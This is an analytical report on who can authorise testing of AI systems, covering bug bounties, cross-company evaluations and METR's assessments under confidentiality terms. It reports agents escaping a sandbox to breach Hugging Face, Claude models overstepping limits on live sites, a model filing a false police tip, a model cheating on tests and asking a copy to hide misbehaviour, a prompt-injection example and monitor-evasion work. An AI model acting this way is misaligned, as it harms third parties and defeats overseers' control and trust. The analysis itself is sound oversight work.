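OpenAI has run its bug bounty on Bugcrowd, a rival to HackerOne, where HackerOne's badge would not appear. For red teaming, it vets and selects its own network of outside researchers. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI commissions each engagement and that some members take part for as little as five to ten hours a year. Neither the announcement nor these programmes show that a leading AI developer has adopted the statement, so for now it is better evidence of what a company could promise than of what researchers can rely on.

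### A hospital chatbot that depends on three other companies

Suppose a hospital adopts the statement for a chatbot that answers patients' questions about appointments, medicines and insurance. The hospital wrote the chatbot's instructions and filters, but the underlying model is Anthropic's Claude, which runs on AWS's computers. The chatbot can also look up claims in an insurer's records, using a login the insurer gave the hospital. Readers can check the example against the rules that Anthropic and AWS have published.

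| Layer | Who can permit a test | What the hospital's promise leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's web page, instructions and filters | The hospital | Little, if the chatbot is in scope and the researcher acts in good faith and reports the work. Prosecutors and patients remain free to act. |
| The language model | Anthropic | Anthropic can block the requests or restrict the account through which they arrive. |
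| The computers it runs on | AWS for its own infrastructure; the hospital for the resources it rents, within AWS's rules | AWS can act against a test that reaches its own systems or another customer's. |
| The insurance records | The insurer | The insurer can sue or go to the police, and patients may have privacy claims. |

The statement does not define "AI system", so it is unclear whether the hospital's promise covers the model inside its chatbot or only the parts the hospital built. A careful hospital would list the covered parts in its programme's scope.

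A researcher who asks the chatbot 200 questions about drug doses and records the wrong answers stays within the first layer, because she is using it much as a patient would. Getting the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions goes beyond that layer, because the hospital has waived its own rule against this but cannot waive Anthropic's rules.

A more serious test would be to upload a letter with a hidden command telling the chatbot to fetch another patient's claims. If the chatbot follows it, the researcher has used only the hospital's website, but the chatbot has used the hospital's login to open a file on the insurer's computer. A court following the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in the Amazon dispute might find that the researcher accessed the insurer's records. The hospital would vouch for the researcher but has not promised to do more. It may also have to treat the event as a data breach.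 HackerOne suggests that clear authorisation may help distinguish research from a reportable breach under some privacy laws, but the hospital cannot waive its patients' rights.

The hospital could avoid most of this by giving researchers a separate copy of the chatbot, connected to invented patient records and a stand-in for the insurer's database. Researchers could test the hidden command there without opening any real patient's file. The test would not show whether the insurer's own defences would have stopped the request, and only the insurer can permit a test of those defences.

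Anthropic's rules support the second row of the table. Its public bug bounty covers only flaws in its infrastructure and code, not jailbreaks, harmful content or hallucinations, although the company asks people to report safety problems by email. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes adversarial testing of its models. The policy also excludes any system that a third party owns, operates or controls, even one under an Anthropic web address. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 forbids users to jailbreak its products for harmful outputs unless the company has authorised it beforehand. Anthropic authorises some of this work through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which builds on its earlier bounties for wide-ranging jailbreaks. The program covers models with Anthropic's stricter safeguards, but it would not cover a wrong drug dose from a hospital's chatbot.

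Anthropic would probably struggle to sue the researcher for breach of contract, because a member of the public who uses the hospital's chatbot has accepted the hospital's terms and may never have seen Anthropic's. But the researcher's prompts reach the model through the hospital's account. If they look like an attack, they put that account at risk, along with the service every patient uses. Anthropic requires researchers in its own bounty to label their requests with their HackerOne name, which helps to tell them apart from attackers. Requests through the hospital's chatbot would normally lack that label, so the hospital should talk to its model provider before it invites anyone to attack the chatbot.

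AWS is more accommodating and lets customers test the resources they rent on listed services without asking first, but its penetration-testing policy excludes AWS's own infrastructure and the services themselves. The hospital therefore already has, in effect, limited permission from AWS, and it could ask the insurer for similar written permission before it opens the programme.

OpenAI (2026) applies the same limit to connected tools. In March it launched a bounty for abuse and safety risks that do not count as security flaws, though ordinary jailbreaks are out of scope. Some of these risks arise when a model uses tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software and data. Researchers who test these connections must follow the terms of the companies that run the tools.

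### When developers test each other's models

AI developers also need permission to test a rival's closed model in ways its terms forbid. In the early summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to run their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and published the results that August. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both worked through the programming interface. Each company also relaxed some of the safeguards around its models that would have interfered with the tests, which an outsider with an ordinary account could not have arranged.

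Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own Claude models, or better, in most of its tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to cooperate with simulated misuse, including requests for help with biological weapons and terrorist attacks. Most models from both companies were sometimes sycophantic, agreeing with users when they should not. OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user's request conflicted with them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On a test of factual questions, Claude declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

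The companies had relaxed their safeguards, so the results describe the models better than they describe the products customers used. A filter in a finished product might, for example, have blocked GPT-4.1's help with a simulated attack. The companies also cautioned against exact comparisons, because each knew its own models better and had different access to them than to the other's. A competitor has the expertise and motive to find faults, but either developer could have refused the exercise.

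Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's general access to Claude at about the time the two companies were finishing their joint evaluation. Wired reported on August 1, 2025 that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared Claude with OpenAI's own models on coding, writing and safety. Anthropic accused OpenAI's technical staff of using Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. It called this a direct violation of its terms, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard industry practice, and that Anthropic still had access to OpenAI's interface. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, later said the withdrawal was unrelated to the joint evaluation.

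Safety testing can be difficult to separate from product development. A developer that checks how often Claude refuses dangerous requests learns something about Claude's safety and can use the same answers to adjust its own model. The public learned of Anthropic's exception for safety tests from a spokesperson's remark to a journalist, so outsiders cannot tell how many requests it allows or who decides whether a test is about safety. More generally, Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees.

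### Research that needs no special permission

A developer can authorise tests only of systems it controls, and can waive only its own claims against the tester. It cannot authorise tests or waive claims on another party's behalf unless that party has given it the power to do so. This does not mean that every study of a model needs a licence from the company that owns it.

Legally, who controls access to a computer and what its users have agreed to generally matter more than who owns the model. For example, Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for renting models, runs copies of Claude in accounts that AWS operates and Anthropic cannot enter. Someone who wants to probe those servers needs permission from AWS, even though Anthropic owns the model. Anthropic controls what people may ask the model largely through contracts.

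Ordinary use within those contracts needs no safe harbour. For example, a journalist can ask several chatbots the same permitted questions about voting rules and publish their mistakes. Some companies' terms allow more. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* points researchers to an exception in its generative AI prohibited use policy for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that Cohere allowed deliberate stress tests and adversarial attacks on its programming interface if researchers disclosed vulnerabilities appropriately. They still considered the limits of this permission ambiguous, and a researcher would need to check the current terms.

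Open-weight models remove most of the problem. A researcher who runs one on their own computer does not access anyone else's system, so their duties come from the licence and the general law. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people run and modify them for almost any purpose. Other licences are stricter. Meta's acceptable-use policy for Llama 3.2 forbids users to intentionally circumvent safety measures, so a study of jailbreaks could breach it even on the researcher's own machine. Meta would have difficulty detecting the breach, but a university's lawyers might still object to the study.

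If the hospital ran an open-weight model on its own servers, it could permit tests of the first three layers itself, subject to the model's licence. It would still need the insurer's consent to test the claims records. A researcher could download the same model and attack that copy without asking the hospital. That would reveal weaknesses in the model, but not whether the hospital's instructions and filters correct them or make them worse.

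A law or a court order can also replace the developer's consent. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, when documents are not enough to judge whether the developer has complied, or when it is investigating serious risks. It can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model, and fine a developer that refuses access. In the New York Times case, Judge Stein upheld an order in January 2026 that required OpenAI to give the newspaper's side 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had resisted providing these records, which are evidence of past conversations but do not let anyone run new tests.

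Legislators could also protect researchers from parties that have promised them nothing, such as the insurer in the hospital example. Brundage and colleagues recommend that both policymakers and developers create safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing. They would protect only work that follows established best practices, and want to do so without leaving a gap in liability for harm.

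## Developers' own tests that reached other people's systems

A developer can authorise tests only on its own systems, even when it is testing its own model. In 2026, during tests by OpenAI and Anthropic, models acted on systems whose owners had not agreed to take part.

### What OpenAI had approved

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a software flaw into a working attack. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available to customers, and a research model that it never planned to release. The models worked as agents, taking many steps on a computer without a person directing each one. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking to find the upper limit of the models' abilities.

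OpenAI intended the agents to stay in a sandbox, a computing environment separate from the internet and the rest of its network. They could fetch software packages through an internal service but had no direct internet access, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The company had therefore permitted attacks on practice targets in an environment it controlled. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to access Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

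The test contributed to the problem. It included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's trials, and the benchmark's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in messages they left for one another. Some agents looked for the answers instead of solving the tasks, and Hugging Face was a likely place to find them. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the agents had pursued only this narrow goal.

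### The intrusion and how it came to light

OpenAI had received several warnings by then. In May, agents in other training runs had reached the internet when they should not have, and an internal team had noticed some of this. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue. On July 4 the agents knocked the internal package service offline, and responders found signs that an intruder had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

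Within about a day, agents were on the public internet again. From July 11 to 13 they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, the computers that serve its customers. They ran their own code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for several internal services. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and contacted law enforcement, according to Above the Law. The software developer Simon Willison recounts that Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent had attacked it, but did not yet know which model was responsible.

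The next day OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the breach had affected its data. On July 19 OpenAI's staff stopped ExploitGym after an alert about unusual activity in the company's network. A day later they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20 that the two incidents were probably connected, and told the public on July 21. The two companies' records matched, so the attribution does not rely only on OpenAI's account.

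OpenAI gave notice quickly once it made the connection, but the break-in had begun nine days earlier. The company accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

### The other people affected

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) repeats the finding that the agents accessed five datasets belonging to Hugging Face customers, all apparently connected with hacking challenges. The agents also read some technical records of customers' searches, but did not affect other customers' models or datasets.

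The agents also entered four accounts on four other services, using credentials already exposed online. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read the contents of the remaining two. A leaked password does not mean that the account holder or the service has agreed to the access. In its July update, OpenAI said it was notifying the owners of the services but did not mention the account holders.

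The agents also took over a program that a customer was running on computers owned by Modal, a cloud company. Modal confirmed that its own platform was intact, but the customer was harder to identify. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later corrected its account of who was behind the program. The program carried the name of a public benchmark, CyberGym, but an unknown third party had set it up. A developer whose test escapes may not know at first whom it has to tell.

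### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration and said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret." Hugging Face then published a 23-page reconstruction of the attack, which, as Fortune (2026) reported, added to the pressure on OpenAI to publish more of its own evidence. On July 31 Delangue called for a way to hold companies accountable for mistakes that lead to cyberattacks, but said Hugging Face would not take legal action for the time being, according to The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*

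Hugging Face's decision leaves its customers, the owners of the other accounts and prosecutors free to act.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down ExploitGym, stopped using the research model and put its weights in restricted storage. It now prohibits high-risk tests from reaching the internet directly or through another service, except for a cached service for certain work. It also expanded its monitoring of the agents' written reasoning. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

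OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company made the estimate after learning what to look for. Better detection alone would also not have been enough, since staff investigated an alert in June and let the test run. OpenAI's plan to decide in advance who can stop a test may therefore matter as much as the new monitors. The plan also assigns responsibility for notifying affected parties "where appropriate", but sets no deadline.

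### Anthropic's tests on live websites

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own records on July 23. Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day. A week later it announced that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Two of the organisations had not noticed. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left them connected, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

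In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, in which a model gained administrator access to a machine and viewed one person's personal information. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* names Irregular, a company that builds security tests, as the partner in all four cases.

Anthropic published another report on October 9, 2026, about less serious actions on real websites. Some of the tests included live web access. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for random webpages and then carry them out. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect.

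Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not forbid submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone. That may explain the model's behaviour, but the police still received a false statement that appeared to come from a witness.

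The site marked the tip as spam and did not forward it to investigators. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip, on September 28, and told the police nine days later, on October 7. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reported that the police then published their own account, for the sake of transparency, before Anthropic's report came out. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

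Other cases in the report were clearer breaches of a limit. During one evaluation, an unreleased model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form but submitted the real one several times. Claude Mythos Preview ran commands on a university's server without permission to finish a calculation. Mythos 5 obtained public data from a state agency without paying the fee, while a company researcher was using it for ordinary work. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes these cases and Anthropic's main response, which was to suspend live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension alone would not prevent a repeat of the Mythos 5 case, which happened outside an evaluation.

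Anthropic is also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. The Associated Press reported that the company had briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*).

### How the two cases compare

The table compares the Hugging Face intrusion with the best-documented case in Anthropic's October report.

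| | Hugging Face intrusion | False tip to Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's consent | None | Anyone could use the form, but the police wanted real information |
| Who discovered it | Hugging Face, then OpenAI separately | Anthropic |
| Time from first act to notice | 9 days | 81 days |
| Known harm | Stolen credentials and code, some access to customer data, and the cost of investigation and repair | A false record, which no investigator received |
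| Developer's response | Joint investigation, tighter isolation, more monitoring | End of the test, suspension of live internet access in evaluations, changes to training |

Consent is harder to judge in the police case because a public form invites submissions. That invitation covers only submissions that serve the form's purpose, which an invented sighting does not. Anthropic could have avoided the problem by testing on copies of websites or by asking a few site owners to take part. Asking owners was impractical in this test because the pages were selected at random.

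Whether the people affected noticed an incident depended partly on its size. Hugging Face investigated a large intrusion and announced it publicly, which gave OpenAI something to compare with its own records. A single false tip in a spam folder goes unnoticed, so the people affected may depend entirely on the developer to find it. That can take a very large search. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts for its September review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

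Anthropic says the actions in its October report had minimal impact. The police's account of the Philadelphia case supports this for the practical effects, but the police also stressed that it was serious for an AI system to pose as a witness. Outsiders cannot check the impact in most of the other cases because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names to protect their systems.

### Who is responsible when nobody intended the access

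American law is fairly clear about a person who does what OpenAI's agents did. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that someone who knowingly exploited a previously unknown flaw to enter another organisation's systems would commit a crime. If that person were an OpenAI employee trying to do well in a company exercise, OpenAI would be liable for the harm even if it had hired and trained them carefully. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, explains that this rule of employer liability does not extend to AI agents, which are neither employees nor legal persons.

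Intent is an obstacle to a criminal case against the developer, because the CFAA requires prosecutors to show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who helped shape the Justice Department's policy on good-faith research, said in CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) that he would not look to the current Act for a charge. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon Law, thought only the first company could plead ignorance, because everyone now knows what these models can do. His argument is stronger for future incidents than for this one, but even then, a general awareness that agents might escape does not amount to knowing that they are entering a particular company's servers.

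Schneier asked why OpenAI should not face charges, and compared the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. A jury convicted Robert Morris, the graduate student who released it, under the CFAA although he had not meant to cause damage. The appeals court held that it was enough that he had intended the program to enter other people's computers. The OpenAI incident differs in that the company had tried to contain its agents.

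The law firm Ballard Spahr suggests in Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) that a company could be liable under the CFAA's provision on reckless damage if it deliberately disables safeguards while leaving a network connection in place. However, that provision also requires intentional access, which would remain the main difficulty even if the company was reckless about the damage.

The Ninth Circuit's August ruling on Perplexity's shopping assistant offers some support for holding an agent's operator responsible. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) simplified the ruling in its headline to say that an AI agent cannot violate hacking law, but its user might. A developer that tests its own agent is also its user. The comparison is imperfect because Amazon's customers had asked the assistant to shop on Amazon, whereas nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to visit Hugging Face.

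A civil claim for negligence may be more promising because the burden of proof is lower and the claimant does not have to show intent. The claimant must still show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Weil thinks this could be difficult, because there is no established standard for containing an advanced model and the developer holds most of the evidence. OpenAI could also argue that testing without safeguards was a reasonable way to learn about a dangerous ability. But its technical report has since given claimants useful evidence, including the decision to continue after the June alert. Ryan Calo, another law professor, told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that later claimants should find it easier to prove that such an incident was foreseeable.

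Weil prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm even if it was careful, as the keeper of a wild animal does. Victims would not have to prove what went wrong inside the company. But developers would also pay for accidents that no reasonable precaution could have prevented, which might discourage some useful safety tests.

Since January 2026, defendants in California who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, relies on this rule in a lawsuit it filed against OpenAI on September 29. Its central claim, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), is that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's computers without permission or caused the access. The rule removes a defence, but LASST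 still has to prove knowledge. LASST alleges that OpenAI's staff either knew or were wilfully blind, according to Lotz's *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026).

LASST also has to show that it has the right to sue, since Hugging Face is not a party to the case. It says the incident forced it to divert staff and money to educating regulators and the public. That argument has some support, because California's Supreme Court accepted a similar loss in 2023, when a doctors' association sued the insurer Aetna. LASST wants an injunction against further unauthorised access. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

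The false tip raises a different legal question, because the police found no unauthorised access to their systems. Pennsylvania makes it an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime, but only if the person knows they have no such information. Nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it, so a prosecutor would again have trouble proving knowledge.

British law may have a similar gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya asks whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real cyber harm, a situation the Computer Misuse Act of 1990 did not anticipate. In the United States, senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would extend the CFAA to the operators of AI agents. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, reports that no prosecutor had charged OpenAI by mid-October,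 although California's attorney general had opened an inquiry.

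## Evaluations under a confidentiality agreement: METR's 2026 assessments

METR tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in 2023, when it was still part of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. This caused some confusion about whether METR was an auditor, and it later said that its tests should not be considered audits. It had worked under a confidentiality agreement, with no right or duty to share its findings outside the companies, and nobody formally expected its results to influence a release. OpenAI also had not let the team fine-tune GPT-4 or test the final version. By 2026 METR had much better access, but the companies still controlled some of what it could publish.

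### Access and approval in the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation

On June 26, 2026 METR published a summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that broke into Hugging Face two weeks later. METR lists what OpenAI provided:

- the finished model, through the API, and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards
- the model's raw chain of thought, also through the API
- a guide for outside assessors on setting up Codex, OpenAI's software for running the model as a coding agent
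- updated answers to parts of a questionnaire that METR had written for its Frontier Risk Report

The list does not include the model's weights, its training data or OpenAI's internal monitoring systems.

METR worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the summary before publication. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the reviewers would check for confidential information and not judge METR's conclusions about risk. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight on the public's behalf.

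OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. One lets testers publish their work for non-commercial purposes if OpenAI approves it in writing first. Outputs are confidential under this excerpt if they come from a model, version or snapshot that OpenAI has not released by the planned publication date. Companies do not normally release versions without safeguards, so results from those versions would remain confidential even after the version with safeguards was released. If OpenAI shelved a model because a tester found it too dangerous, the tester would need OpenAI's permission to explain why. In another excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so METR's own contract may differ.

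Redactions from METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 give some idea of what such reviews remove. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, said they included details of an "assurance checklist" and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. He said none of them affected METR's conclusions. The longer extracts would still have helped other researchers check how METR had interpreted the model's reasoning.

### Three estimates from one set of tests

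METR wanted to measure the model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* defines this as the length of task a model can complete half the time, judged by how long the task takes a person. It does not measure how long the model can keep running. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* gives two examples: training a simple classifier takes a person about 45 minutes, and training a robust image model takes about four hours. METR tests a model on software tasks of many lengths and estimates the task length at which its success rate falls to half.

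GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on METR's tasks. In some intermediate submissions, it included hidden code that revealed the tests METR would use to grade its work. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had run with the same agent software, although it thinks the wording of prompts and instructions also affects the rate. METR's estimate depended on how it counted the cheating attempts.

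| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates differ so much because they depend heavily on the longest tasks. If METR counts every cheating attempt on those tasks as a failure, the model's success rate drops to half at a shorter task length, so the estimate is low. This may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Counting the attempts as successes assumes that it could have solved all of them honestly. The model then fails too rarely for METR to measure where its success rate drops to half, so METR has to extrapolate well beyond the range it considers reliable.

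Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The resulting interval runs from 13 hours to more than five years of full-time work.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The figures are also not reliable enough to rank GPT-5.6 Sol against its competitors. METR had estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder, and 16 hours is well inside the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol under the standard method.

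### Conclusions that depended on OpenAI's information

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and AI research. It did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or had reached the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. Without a reliable measurement of its own, METR based these judgments on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR's conclusion does not independently confirm those scores, though there is no particular reason to doubt them.

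METR also relied on OpenAI for part of its assessment of the model's behaviour. METR itself had seen the cheating and noticed the model reasoning about the test environment, but it learned from OpenAI about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

METR found this somewhat reassuring. The misbehaviour was fairly obvious, and OpenAI had detected and reported it, so METR thought the company would probably also notice worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. It also credited OpenAI with not training the model on the content of its chain of thought, since a model penalised for what it writes there could learn to conceal its intentions. But METR recognised that if a future model misbehaves less, it may have improved or it may have learned to avoid detection. To tell the difference, an evaluator would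 need deep access to internal systems, which a traditional pre-release test does not provide.

The Hugging Face intrusion soon revealed another limit of these assessments. OpenAI's staff had let the hacking test continue despite an alert, and an evaluator who sees only the model and the incidents a company reports cannot easily assess how its staff will react to the next alert.

An employee of METR and an employee of Redwood Research later spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and they found a number of new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*.

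### How four companies joined the Frontier Risk Report

METR conducted a broader assessment earlier in the year under different terms. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined whether AI agents working inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR assessed the companies and their internal use of AI, whether or not they were about to release a model. It wants to repeat the assessment periodically, because a model can be dangerous inside a company long before customers can use it.

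For the period from February 16 to March 16, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model or models, including the raw chains of thought. Each company also supplied non-public information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which runs to more than 300 pages, according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the agreements.

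METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against security measures and monitoring. It expected agents to become substantially more capable of this within months.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a courtesy draft a week before planned publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements, though OpenAI still had the right to approve the GPT-5.6 Sol summary in June. The companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could leave the project for any reason, and METR would not tell the public.

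### What silent exit and redaction can hide

A company could read its private report and then leave the assessment because the findings were bad. Suppose METR assesses six companies and finds serious gaps in monitoring at three, and two of those three then leave. The public report would cover four companies, one of which has serious gaps. Readers would conclude that the problem affects a quarter of companies when METR found it in half, even if every statement in the report were true. Nothing suggests that a company left the actual pilot, but the agreements allowed one to leave without readers finding out.

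The option can influence a report even if no company uses it. An evaluator who wants to keep a company involved has a reason to describe a problem gently or accept a questionable redaction. METR acknowledges that its need for strong working relationships affected the design of the pilot and some of its later decisions. For example, it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions.

METR told readers about redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that this judgement was subjective. Companies removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mark these removals individually. Even if no single removal mattered much, together they leave readers with less evidence than METR had. The removals may also make a company look worse than it is. For example, a description of a good monitoring system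 might reassure readers but also help an attacker, so a careful company would remove it. If METR anonymised a weakness by attributing it to an unnamed company, no company would have to answer for it, and readers might suspect all four.

METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Leaving out weak claims is ordinary caution, but customers and lawmakers would have good reason to want to know which company had the weakest safeguards.

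METR accepted these limits because it needed the companies' cooperation for a process that had no established template. A company that can leave quietly takes less of a risk by joining. In return, METR got more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in its previous work with companies. It stands by its conclusions but says that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, and it wants clearer disclosure standards for future assessments. Publishing the list of participants at the start would be one easy improvement, because readers could then see if a company had left.

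### Publication rights since the pilot

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI expressed similar support a few days later. On October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over evaluators' publications, according to Reuters' sources. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, but confirmed that it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it had not worked with before. OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

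Ten days later, Anthropic announced three tiers of access, described in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier, which includes the biology testing group SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. The highest tier, which includes METR, adds access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to many internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

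Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings under these terms, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may say that it disagrees with a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. This would help readers notice a disputed redaction, although they could not judge who was right.

In a separate project, from August 12 to October 29, METR used internal data and staff interviews to study how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. It concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most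 of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to trust its judgement more than was ideal.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. But he said the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to move faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. The safety reason is serious, but it supports the same redactions as the commercial one, so outsiders cannot tell which mattered more.

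METR's access still gave readers a new estimate of the acceleration. It was higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic had published earlier because it included models that Anthropic had not released. But some conclusions are almost impossible to assess. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months, but said it lacked confidence in this finding. As Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of those obstacles. So other outside specialists cannot check it for mistakes that METR missed.

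### What government testers receive

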